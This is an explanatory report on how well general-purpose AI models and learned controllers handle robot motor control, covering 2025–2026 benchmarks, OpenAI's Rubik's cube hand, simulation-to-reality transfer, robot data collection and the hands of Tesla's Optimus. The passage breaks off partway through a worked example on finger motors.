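Beijing held its second World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, with household, industrial and rescue events as well as races. One humanoid ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, according to Ibrahim and Chan's *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans* (2026). Another of the same model ran 400 metres in 39.7 seconds, more than three seconds faster than the human record, according to CP24's *robots can outrun humans but can they plug in a cable* (2026). But humanoids struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails, Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports. In a simulated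 firefighting mission, nine of 12 humanoid teams failed, according to eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills* (2026).

The sprint times show that electric motors can move a robot's legs very fast, but a hand has much less room for motors and has to hold on to the hammer when it hits the nail. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, puts more of the blame on control. He thinks the hardest part of practical tasks is recognising that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next, for example when a cable lies at the wrong angle or a package shifts. A human-level AI ought to be good at that. A test in which a skilled person teleoperated the same humanoids with the same hammers would help to show how much of the trouble came from the robots' hands.

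## General-purpose AI models given control of a robot

The most direct way to test whether general knowledge gives a model motor control is to connect the strongest general-purpose models to robots. In some experiments the model only decides where a wheeled robot should drive, while in others it chooses every movement of an arm.

### A delivery robot with no arms

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by giving them practical jobs, began with a robot that takes almost no motor skill to control. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) connected six models to a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. Each model looked at photos and a map, then picked a command such as driving forward, turning, going to a point on the map or sending someone a message.

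The job was to deliver butter to someone in an office. Each model had five attempts at the whole delivery and five at each of its five parts. Three people did the same tasks using the same commands through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
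| Work out which bag holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer has taken the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

The other three models averaged 27%, 23% and 7%. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.1 turned the robot to see the bags better, overshot, turned back too far and gave up because it was lost. Sharrock and colleagues attribute its 60% score for route planning mostly to luck, because the models kept picking points in a straight line through walls until the robot drifted around a corner. Grok 4 sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing a delivery.

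The people's scores show that the robot and its commands were good enough for the job. The models lacked spatial reasoning and common sense, which a human-level AI would presumably have. The models are also a year old, and five attempts per task is a small sample.

One of the six models, Gemini ER 1.5, is part of Google DeepMind's robot system Gemini Robotics 1.5. It does the reasoning and planning, and a separate vision-language-action model moves the robot. Butter-Bench didn't test that second model. Gemini ER 1.5 has extra training for work with robots, but it averaged 27%, compared with 40% for the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may have scored lower because it is a smaller model than Pro, since it answers about as fast as the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

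### Programming a robot dog and a drone

A model can also write software for a robot that can already walk. In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Anthropic's model Claude took about half as long as the other. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball autonomously.

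In *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) then tried the programming tasks without a human team. Claude Opus 4.7 worked on a laptop that a researcher had plugged into the robot, and the researcher did little more than approve its commands. In 2025, Opus 4.1 had failed to connect to the robot by itself. Over three trials, Opus 4.7 averaged less than 10 minutes for four tasks that had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the other team 361. It wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude.

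Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot dog behind the ball and tried to push it back, but with too little control. The human volunteers had succeeded with a hand controller after some practice, because they could see the ball going off course and adjust their next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball. The robot's body was therefore adequate for the task, but Opus 4.7 couldn't control it well enough.

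Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a similar test by Andon Labs, in which a drone has to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs split the job into five parts and compared 15 models with algorithms that its staff had developed with help from AI models that write and run code. In its best simulated runs, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat those algorithms on four of the five parts, though its average run did so on only three. Its remaining weakness was turning video of the office into a 3D map. When Fable 5 controlled the real drone, it followed a person more closely than Andon Labs' algorithm did, but errors in its map led it to fly the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

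### Controlling an arm directly

Unlike following a person with a drone, handling objects involves contact. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on several robot bodies, including a simulated seven-joint arm in a kitchen, with tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, then chose the hand's next movement. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of 200 attempts, and many of the others never succeeded.

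Berman and colleagues also paired the models with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that proposed each movement. The general-purpose model could accept, change or replace the proposal. Success rose sharply for every model, but on tasks MolmoAct had learned, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview was among the models that overruled MolmoAct too often. The pairing was more useful on three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all, because Mythos Preview completed a significant share of them.

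A model can also control the arm by writing a program for it. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models this way and found that they depended heavily on ready-made building blocks from human engineers. Success rates fell as the experimenters took these away. Letting a model see what its program had done and try again made up for some of the loss.

### Tests of the newest models

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by October *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) listed five technical reports on using it to control a robot. The broadest test so far, *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also includes the newest models from Anthropic and Google. It gave coding agents hundreds of hard tasks on simulated robots, from untying knots to playing football with humanoids. Each agent had one attempt at each task and could control the robot step by step,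 write a program or train a controller.

In the standard setting, the agent had only the robot's sensors and usually couldn't restart, but the simulation paused while it thought. In the real-time setting, the simulation kept running. With full access, the agent could look up the exact position of every object and restart any number of times before submitting a recorded movement or a program for the robot to run.

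| Model | Standard (456 tasks) | Real time (54 tasks) | Full access (391 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6% | 31.5% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0% | 7.4% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1% | 9.3% | 42.7% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10.1% | 7.4% | 37.6% |

These scores understate how well the models can do on robot tasks in general, because Wang and colleagues left out most tasks that seemed easy or that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, had already solved.

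Astra solved 191 tasks with full access that it failed in the standard setting. This matters for the software argument because the simulated robot was the same in both settings, so its body could evidently do those tasks. However, a simulation repeats itself exactly, so some of the successful movements may have been lucky ones that wouldn't work reliably on a real robot.

Wang and colleagues then tested parts of the full access separately. On the 391 tasks common to both settings, Astra's success rate rose from 28% to 45% when it knew the exact position of every object, to 53% when it could restart, and to 68% with both. Knowing the positions barely helped where a task needed precision, such as a tight fit. Of 91 failures at such points, Astra avoided 19% when it just tried again, 21% when it also knew the positions, and 36% when it could restart. Astra therefore seems to need practice at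 precise work, since poor perception isn't the main reason it fails there.

Astra has also controlled real arms with two-finger grippers. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gave it three attempts at each of 16 household tasks and sorted the tasks by the kind of contact they require.

| What the task requires | Examples | Successes on real arms |
|---|---|---|
| A suitable grasp and good alignment | Nesting cups, hanging up a hat | 12 of 15 |
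| Control of force as well | Wiping a whiteboard, pulling the cap off a marker | 10 of 21 |
| Letting go and making contact again, while controlling force | Unscrewing a bottle cap, sweeping up three scattered blocks | 0 of 12 |

Results in a matching simulation were similar, again with no successes in the hardest group. Astra often made some progress, such as turning a cap without removing it. The gripper can't turn far enough to unscrew a cap in one go, so the arm has to release it, turn back and grip again, which makes the task harder for any controller. But teleoperators have cracked eggs and minced garlic with two-jaw grippers, so a person could very probably sweep up three blocks with these arms.

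*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) directly compares AI models with a person controlling the same robot. One AI agent wrote tools for a pair of simulated arms, such as a pick-and-place command that handles every step from approaching an object to releasing it. Another agent then looked at the scene, chose a tool and specified where to use it. Across five tasks, including folding clothes and pouring liquid, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts and Astra in 13. A person using the same tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23. The arms and tools were therefore good enough for at least 23 of the 25 attempts, and the models did worse because of how they used them.

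### Slow models and fast robots

Large models also take too long to answer. Berman and colleagues estimate that a legged robot needs a new command about every 12 milliseconds. The models they tested took 2.5 to 5 seconds to answer even without a separate reasoning step, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. That is also too slow to catch a cup knocked off a 75 cm table, which hits the floor in 0.4 seconds. With a lot of reasoning, a typical answer took 15 to 60 seconds.

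Many experiments avoid the problem by pausing the simulation. The robotics company Galbot did so when it tested whether Astra could guide a humanoid through an obstacle course. In Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a 30-second run took 250 calls to the model, averaging almost 40 seconds each, so the simulation was paused for about two and three-quarter hours. The robot didn't reach the goal in any of its five attempts.

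Robot builders usually deal with this by pairing a slow planner with a fast controller. The planner might decide every few seconds what to pick up next, while the controller keeps adjusting the arm. Gemini Robotics 1.5 and Figure's Helix are both built this way. Helix's planner had only 7 billion parameters, partly because small models respond faster. In Ge and colleagues' system, ordinary software sends the arms new positions about 50 times a second while the large model waits for the movement to finish.

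People similarly tighten a slipping grip automatically, without planning the correction. A slow planner therefore doesn't rule out human-like skill, as long as a faster system controls contact with the object.

A coding agent can sometimes write that faster part itself. In the real-time setting of the *Embodied First Exam*, models used a program to control the robot in 97% of the attempts that Wang and colleagues sampled. Astra solved 23 of the 54 tasks when the clock paused and 17 when it kept running, a drop of only about a quarter. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 10 to 4 and Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5.

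Ge and colleagues found that two models succeeded in 24% of attempts when they wrote a complete program for each task in advance, and in 56% when they used the same tools one at a time, choosing each after seeing the result of the last. Writing programs for fast control, such as balancing, also takes a separate skill. Several models could write a program that balanced a simulated robot dog for nearly two seconds, but none got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

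Training a controller may work better than writing one by hand. In the simulated football match, which requires a humanoid to walk, some agents had a graphics processor and reinforcement learning software. In 20 attempts with these tools, agents trained a controller 17 times and won four times, always with a trained controller. Agents without these tools won none of their 20 attempts.

Speed is therefore unlikely to be a lasting obstacle. Some jobs can be done slowly. In a test cited by Ge and colleagues, Astra placed a block correctly in 19 of 20 trials, taking 2.5 minutes on average. Models will probably get faster too. But Astra fails at many tasks even when its surroundings don't change while it computes, so a faster model that chose the same movements would still fail to unscrew the bottle cap.

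### The gap between thinking and handling

Astra does far better at abstract problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a test where the player must work out how an unfamiliar game-like environment behaves. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that lets it keep more of its earlier reasoning. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

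The percentages aren't directly comparable, because each test's designers chose its difficulty. The tasks give a better idea of the gap. Most mathematicians would struggle with the FrontierMath problems, while a child can sweep three blocks into a dustpan. Astra failed to sweep up the blocks in all six attempts, three of them with real arms. This fits Moravec's observation that machines often find hard what people find easy, although Astra's successes with cups and hats are more than he could have expected from a machine that learned mostly from text and pictures.

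### Missing data or poor connections

The gap has two main explanations. One is that general-purpose models have seen too few examples of movement. Physical Intelligence takes this view, and the failure of its fine-tuned comparison model to complete any chore supports it. The other is that the models already have much of the necessary ability, but nobody has trained them to use it on robots or given them suitable controls. If that is right, better software could close much of the gap without years of data collection.

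Some small changes to the controls have had large effects. Berman and colleagues let models move a cursor over the gripper camera's image to find out what was at a given point and how far away it was. On ten of the kitchen tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. More time to reason made little difference to most models. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Astra solved 34% of the standard tasks when it ran in OpenAI's coding software and 22% in Anthropic's. Ge and colleagues found that replacing step-by-step control with tools raised the average of four models from 18% to 53%, though much of that gain came from one of the five tasks, whose tool did more of the work.

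Results on simple pick-and-place tasks also support the second explanation. On ten simulated tasks, mostly of this kind, the Galbot researchers found that Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when it controlled the arm alone. Three models trained specifically to control robots, but not on these tasks, each succeeded in 17 or 18.

However, Astra did poorly by itself on tasks that involve contact with the fingers. The Galbot researchers tested it on ten tasks with simulated robot hands, giving up to 100 points for progress on each. Astra averaged 16.6 alone. A vision-language-action model that had learned from 100 demonstrations of each task averaged 44.2, and the two together averaged 61.6. Astra changed only 12% of the movements in the combined system, mostly to recover from missed grasps and bad placements. Finger coordination came largely from the demonstrations.

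So poor connections seem to explain much of the trouble with choosing and placing objects, while missing experience seems to explain more of the trouble with contact. Not all of that experience has to come from human demonstrators. Astra gained most at precise work when it could restart and try again, and the football controllers learned by practising in simulation. A human-level AI that started with no motor skill might acquire it in the same way, by training a controller. On a real robot, though, every practice attempt takes time and wears out parts.

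### What rising scores would show

Berman and colleagues combined their results into a score between 0 and 1, which rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. Models improved most steadily at supervising a controller that could already move the robot. Direct control improved less consistently, though newer models were better at reaching and grasping an object before something went wrong. Ilie and colleagues say the progress with the robot dog didn't come from any concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics skills. If so, general training also produces at least some skill with robots.

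Rising scores won't always support that conclusion. Developers may start training their models on robot recordings or simulated practice, and Wang and colleagues suggest using their full-access setting to generate training data. Improvement from such training would show that the models had lacked data. Higher scores could also come from better tools, or from better planning on tasks that involve little contact.

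The clearest sign that motor control comes with general intelligence would be a new model unscrewing the bottle cap with the same gripper and controls, but no robot training. Even that would show only that the model could do a task the gripper already allowed. If models matched human operators across many tasks and then stopped improving, the limit would more likely be the robots' bodies than the models.

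## A robot hand trained in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube

An AI that controls a robot hand badly might still train a separate controller that does it well, as the agents in the simulated football match did. In the best-known attempt to train a hand this way, OpenAI got one to turn a Rubik's cube in 2019. People ran the project, but much of their work was programming and running simulations, which a human-level AI could take over.

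OpenAI's robotics team started by stacking blocks with a two-finger gripper. To find a harder task, it asked roboticists at a conference what would impress them. Peter Welinder, who led the team, recalls in Weights & Biases' *Peter Welinder — Deep Reinforcement Learning and Robotics* that the two answers that stood out were robots with many joints and tasks that involve contact; a robot hand turning a Rubik's cube combines both.

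OpenAI mounted a Shadow hand, which was already on sale, inside a cage with three cameras and a motion-capture system that tracked its fingertips (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the controller only had to rotate the top face by 90 degrees or flip the cube to bring another face to the top.

### From simulation to a real hand

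Sim-to-real transfer usually goes like this:

1. Engineers build a virtual copy of the robot and the object, and adjust it until it moves like the real thing.
2. They write a reward function, which is code that scores the robot's behaviour. OpenAI's gave 5 points for each completed move, took away 20 for dropping the cube, and also rewarded progress towards the next move.
3. Many simulated copies of the robot practise at once, and reinforcement learning makes the movements that scored well more likely.
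4. The simulator keeps changing its own physics during this practice, which is called domain randomization.
5. Engineers copy the finished controller onto the real robot. If it fails there, they look for what the simulation got wrong and train again.

The fourth step is there because no simulation is exact. A controller trained with only one level of friction may fail when the real level is slightly different, but one that can handle a wide range is more likely to work.

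Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice of range. For each quantity, the simulator picks a random value between a lower limit L and an upper limit H. Both limits start at the same value, based on measurements of the real robot. Sometimes the simulator sets the quantity to L or H and averages the controller's scores there. It then moves that limit outwards by a fixed step if the average is high, or back inwards if it is low. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the cube's weight from 36 to 158 g.

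They trained the vision system the same way, on computer-generated images with varied lighting, colours and camera positions. Without this variation, the system located simulated cubes to within about 3 mm on average but misplaced real ones by 69 mm. Adding the variation reduced the error on real cubes to about 6 mm.

The controller also had memory, which let it adapt to the cube it was holding. In simulation, its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones. When the researchers disabled a random joint partway through, the controller failed more often for a while and then partly recovered. It trained for about 13,000 simulated years, which took several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines.

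### Success rates and the sensor cube

Akkaya and colleagues tested the real hand by giving it a solved cube and having it carry out a fixed scramble, which is as difficult as unscrambling the cube. The full sequence had 43 moves, with 26 rotations and 17 flips. Each controller had ten trials.

| Controller | How it knew the angles of the faces | Average moves | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
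|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ranges, two weeks' training | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks' training | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months of training | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same controller | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The full scramble is about as hard as a Rubik's cube gets, since almost every position takes fewer than 26 quarter turns to solve. Two successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate between about 3% and 56%. If the hand's chance of success were the same and independent for each move, a hand that completed all 43 moves 20% of the time would succeed at about 96% of individual moves. To finish the sequence 99% of the time, it could fail only about once in 4,300 moves.

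The best results depended on a cube with sensors that sent the angles of its faces over Bluetooth. Irpan (2019), a robot-learning researcher, was disappointed that OpenAI's blog post didn't make this clear. Even for the camera-only test, the researchers cut a corner out of each centre sticker so that the vision system could detect which way a face had turned. Real objects rarely have such sensors or markings. However, the controller used no tactile sensors. It may have needed them less because the cube's sensors showed whether a face was turning, which a person would partly judge by feel.

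Every controller in the table used the same type of hand, so the rise from 1.8 moves to 26.8 came from software. This is good evidence that the hardware on sale in 2019 could do much more than its controllers had made it do. It also shows that a robot needn't be limited to what a human operator can do with it. Working a Rubik's cube with one hand is tricky even for people, and a controller can practise for far longer than any teleoperator.

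### A fragile hand

Welinder's team expected solving the cube in simulation to take about six months. By his account it took two or three weeks, though Irpan puts it at two months. The team then expected the real hand to take another month or so, but it took about two years.

The hand kept breaking, which caused part of the delay. Newly trained controllers drove its motors at full speed in different directions, and within an hour a thumb or little finger might be loose or "hanging off by a thread". The manufacturer's staff, who ran the hand for five minutes at a time, were horrified to see OpenAI run it all day. The team could wait a month to get it back from repairs.

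The hand that turned the cube differed slightly from the catalogue model. OpenAI and the manufacturer had strengthened some of its parts and added more rubber to its fingertips. A larger pulley made the wrist tendon last more than three times as long, and new tensioners made the finger tendons last roughly five to ten times as long. OpenAI also limited the force of each motor, so some of the improvement came from gentler control.

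Welinder calls hardware the biggest bottleneck in robotics projects, while Hausman says intelligence has always been the bottleneck. The Rubik's cube hand gives some support to both views. Better software greatly improved what the hand could do, but the hand's fragility slowed work on that software. A human-level AI running the same project would have had to wait for the same repairs unless it had spare hands.

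The result didn't lead to a product. MIT Technology Review (2018) had called the project's earlier block-turning hand far too clumsy for a factory or warehouse. Oitzman (2021) reported in *OpenAI abandons robotics research* that OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team by July 2021.

### Why contact is hard to simulate

Simulation has worked much better for walking than for handling objects. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) notes that simulation has led to widespread industrial use of legged robots, while moving objects within a hand remains "challenging and not fully addressed".

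Friction is one reason. Suppose a fingertip presses on an object with 2 newtons and the simulator sets the coefficient of friction at 0.5. In simulation, the finger holds against a sideways force of up to 1 newton. If the real coefficient is 10% lower, at 0.45, the finger slips at 0.9 newtons, so a sideways force of 0.95 newtons that was safe in simulation makes the robot drop the object. When several fingers hold an object, one slip also changes the load on all the others.

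Small differences in shape also matter. Goldberg (2025) writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that an error of less than a millimetre can make the difference between carrying a glass of water and dropping it. OpenAI's first simulated cube had pieces with perfectly sharp edges, so a face would turn only if the others were almost exactly aligned. Trimming the edges by 1.4 mm fixed this. Irpan points out that adding tendons and pulleys to the model of the hand and recalibrating it raised the number of face rotations from 4.8 to 14.3.

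Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the pose of a rigid block, but a simulator might represent a towel as 5,000 connected points, each with three coordinates. Any part of the towel can also fold over and touch another, and how it moves depends on the weave and whether it is damp.

Domain randomization helps only with physics that the simulator includes. Irpan's example is a simulator without magnetism. A controller trained in it won't learn how two magnets move, however much the simulator varies friction and mass.

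### Language models that set up the training

Writing a reward function takes skill. If a robot earns points only for a complete spin of a pen, it may never complete one by chance, leaving it nothing to learn from. A robot rewarded for keeping its fingertips near the pen may just hold it without spinning it. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to write reward functions.

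GPT-4 read the simulator's code and a description of the task, then wrote 16 reward functions. The system trained a controller with each one and gave GPT-4 a written summary of the best one's results, including how each part of the score changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 more, based on the best so far. Each search had five rounds and each task had five searches, so the system could try up to 400 functions per task.

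GPT-4's best functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. The experts had designed the tasks, and Ma and colleagues used training settings tuned to suit the experts' functions. GPT-4 had many more attempts, but an AI would have that advantage in practice too. Ma and colleagues also got a simulated Shadow hand to spin a pen rapidly by adding training that moved from easier to harder versions of the task. This doesn't show that the real hand's motors and tendons could keep up.

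Language models can also help with domain randomization. *DexSim2Real* (2026) uses a general-purpose model to guide transfer from simulation to a real four-fingered hand with tactile sensors, and compares its method with DrEureka, an earlier one of this kind. If GPT-4 could already do part of this work in 2023, a human-level AI could probably do nearly all of the programming, but it would still have to test the result on a real hand.

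### Recent results on real hands

Transfer from simulation to real hands now works well for some tasks. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) starts with a single video of a person doing a task, then has a robot hand practise in simulation. On a real robot, the method averaged 95.7% success across seven tasks, with ten starting positions for the object in each. Controllers that learned by trial and error without the video succeeded in only 16 of 35 trials when they controlled just the fingers, and in one of 33 when they also controlled the arm. The video therefore seems to have greatly reduced the trial and error needed. Some of the remaining problems occurred when the hand hid the object from the camera, and touch might have helped there.

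Using different fingers for different jobs is harder. In *HANDFUL* (2026), a robot hand had to hold one object while doing a second job. It succeeded in 10 of 15 trials when the second job was pushing another object, but in only 4 of 15 when it was picking one up. People who teleoperated the hand mostly used the index finger for the second job. A hand practicing in simulation can try grasps that an operator wouldn't think of, which is a reason not to rely on demonstrations alone.

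The gap between simulation and reality remains large when the object has to keep moving in the fingers. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) reports ten trials in which a LEAP Hand, a fairly cheap research hand, turned a cube to one new orientation after another until the cube fell off. The better controller averaged two successes per trial and had none in two of the trials, even though the researchers had calibrated the simulation and randomized its physics. In 2019, OpenAI's best controller averaged 32 with a simple block. The hands, sensors and scoring differ, so the method hasn't necessarily got worse, but the skill evidently doesn't transfer easily to a cheaper set-up.

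A controller trained in simulation can also perform worse after changes to the same set-up. When OpenAI reran its 2018 block-turning controller after modifying the hand and its surroundings, the controller's average fell from 18.8 successes to 4. In the LEAP Hand trials, a controller trained on several kinds of hand did worse than one trained on that hand alone. An AI might therefore need to retrain its controllers for each new hand, though it could do most of the retraining on a computer.

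Learned control can fail even without a gap between simulation and reality. *Dex-X* (2026), which combines human videos with simulated fingertip forces, averaged 65.9% success on a range of tasks in simulation. Fixing the remaining failures would require better learning methods or more practice, since even a perfect simulator wouldn't prevent them.

### The 100,000-year data gap

If simulation can't teach robots everything, they have to learn the rest from real data. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The text alone could take about 86,000 years, assuming the model learns from 15 trillion word fragments, each about three-quarters of a word, and the person reads 250 words a minute without stopping.

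The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings, which its developers had collected in under a year. At that rate, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up. He doesn't think it will take that long, and he expects general-purpose robots eventually, but he argues that teleoperation alone won't supply the data soon.

YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but the videos don't include the commands a robot would need to repeat what people do in them. Goldberg also doubts that software will recover precise finger movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future. *Video2Sim2Real* suggests a way around part of this problem, because practice in simulation can fill in details that the video leaves out, but it covers only seven tasks.

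The weakest part of Goldberg's arithmetic is its assumption that data is collected at a fixed rate. According to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of robot data, or over 11 years of recordings, within a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 9,000 years. Ten thousand robots working around the clock would close it in ten years, and a million would take about five weeks. Levine told Patel that the arms his company uses cost about $3,000 each, compared with $30,000 for the ones he bought when he started his laboratory. At the lower price, 10,000 arms would cost $30 million, not counting the people and equipment needed to keep them running.

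Varied data would be harder to get. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages, but even 100,000 years of sorting data wouldn't teach a robot to cook. The comparison also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a language model. People learn to use their hands within a few years, so a much more efficient way of learning must be possible, even if evolution gave people a head start.

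Levine expects robots to supply the missing data once they are useful enough for people to put them to work. In 2025 he told Patel he hoped this would start within a year or two. He thinks household robots can learn on the job more easily than self-driving cars, because most of their mistakes do little harm. A robot that misfolds a T-shirt can try again and learn from the correction, and a person working alongside it has a good reason to help.

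Goldberg also wants working robots to supply the data, but he doesn't expect learned controllers alone to put robots to work soon. He recommends combining these controllers with conventional engineering, in which people design and test each part of the system separately, and starting with narrow jobs such as parcel sorting. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists about whether to concentrate on data or on this kind of engineering. Human-level AI could help with both, since it could also do much of the engineering.

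### Rehearsing in simulation

Patel asked Levine whether a very advanced AI could simply practise new skills in its own simulations. Levine answered that experience an AI creates for itself "doesn't allow you to learn more about the world". It lets the AI rehearse and compare possible actions, but the facts in a simulator have to come from outside, either from its programmers' knowledge of physics or from the data an AI used to learn it.

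Practice in simulation can still be very useful. For OpenAI's earlier block-turning system, researchers adjusted 264 numbers in the simulated hand to match the real one. With this modest set of measurements, some general physics and a lot of computing, a controller could practise for lifetimes without wearing out the real hand. Goldberg's years of data therefore aren't interchangeable with OpenAI's years of practice, since a robot might need to practise far more than it needs to observe.

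Levine also thinks AI will make better use of simulation once it has learned from enough real experience. A trainee pilot in a simulator pays attention to what will carry over to a real plane, while someone playing a flying game just learns to win the game. A human-level AI would know which of these it was doing. It could notice that a grasp depended on simulated friction that seemed too favourable to be realistic, and test it on a real hand before practising it a million more times.

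### How much time human-level AI could save

A human-level AI could probably speed up the computer work a lot by writing simulators, looking for missing physics in recordings of failed attempts, and trying many training methods in parallel. It might also learn more from each physical trial. How much this would have shortened OpenAI's two years with the real hand is uncertain, since Welinder blames both the repairs and the difficulty of understanding how the hand moved. An AI could have helped much more with understanding the hand's movement than with the repairs.

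Physical trials would still limit the pace of some work. An AI can't calculate the friction of a worn fingertip on a greasy pan from general principles, so someone has to measure it. Testing reliability also takes many attempts. Being 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts requires about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At one attempt a minute, that takes one robot 50 hours and a hundred robots half an hour. Extra robots help much less in testing whether a finger will last two years, although engineers can get an earlier answer by working the finger harder than normal.

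## The hands of Tesla's Optimus

OpenAI's robotics team had to send its robot hand away for repairs. Tesla designs its own hands, writes the AI that controls them and has car factories to build them in, but the hand is still the most troublesome part of Optimus.

Tesla announced its humanoid robot, Optimus, in 2021. A year later an early prototype walked slowly onto a stage and waved, and three men carried out a newer version. Fortune (2022) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, thought the robots in flashy demonstrations were "missing a brain". By October 2025 he was also worried about hands, and told investors that the electromechanical engineering of the hand and forearm was harder than that of all the rest of the robot. He said that the more he studied the human hand, the more he saw good reasons for its four fingers and thumb, and for their different lengths and strengths.

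Musk has also denied that existing hardware is good enough. TechSpot's *Tesla temporarily halts mass production of Optimus robots citing design challenges* quotes him telling investors that Tesla had "tried desperately" to use motors, actuators and sensors already on the market, and that "nothing worked for a humanoid robot at any price". That seems too strong for robots in general, since two-jaw grippers were enough for most of Holson's chores, but Musk wanted a humanoid with human-like hands that Tesla could build by the million. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* gives his eventual price as $20,000 to $30,000. He also has a reason to stress the difficulty, since in October 2025 he said that other robots lack three things, a dexterous hand, AI for the physical world and mass production, and that Tesla was in an almost unique position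 to supply them.

### Three versions of the hand

Optimus Gen 2, which Tesla showed in a 2023 video, had hands with 11 degrees of freedom and touch sensors in the fingers. It moved an egg from one container to another. Teslarati reports that the hands looked so human that some sceptics dismissed the video as computer graphics.

The next hand had 22 degrees of freedom, twice as many as the previous one, plus three in the forearm, according to The Decoder's *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors*. Tesla had moved all the motors into the forearm and covered the fingers and palm with a soft protective layer. Tesla still had to finish adding the touch sensors and fine control of the tendons, and to make the forearm lighter.

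A person was controlling the robot remotely when Tesla demonstrated this hand in 2024. Electrek didn't object to this, but criticised Tesla for not disclosing the remote control at "We, Robot", the event where Optimus served drinks. Musk later told investors that nobody was controlling an Optimus that did kung fu at a film premiere. Even if that is true, kung fu doesn't require a robot to hold anything.

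Teleoperated demonstrations like the one in 2024 are still useful evidence about the hand, but they are short and Tesla chooses the tasks.

Tesla now makes a third version, V3. According to Basenor's *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 Hands Revealed*, a blog post from a company that sells Tesla accessories, each forearm has 25 motors, which would match the earlier count of 22 plus three. Musk told investors in July 2026 that Optimus would have "human and then superhuman dexterity", according to a transcript from AllMind. Outsiders have not yet seen proof of the motor count or the dexterity.

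### Why a finger is hard to power

Each independently controlled joint needs its own motor, or a share of one, and a finger has very little room for motors. Small motors also produce less torque (turning force) for their weight than large ones. If each square millimetre of wire carries the same current, a motor with every dimension halved has an eighth of the weight but only a sixteenth of the torque.

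Gears can make up for this. Suppose the motor turns N times for each turn of the joint. Ignoring losses in the gears:

- joint torque = N × motor torque
- joint speed = motor speed ÷ N
- inertia felt at the joint = N² × motor inertia

The inertia rises with the square of the gear ratio, N, because anything that pushes the joint has to spin the motor N times as fast as the joint turns, and the gears then multiply the motor's resistance by N.

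In an example with illustrative figures, a motor about as wide as a finger drives a finger joint 5 cm from the fingertip. The motor produces 0.01 newton-metres of torque and turns 12,000 times a minute. Its spinning part has an inertia of 10⁻⁷ kg·m², and friction uses up 5% of the torque.

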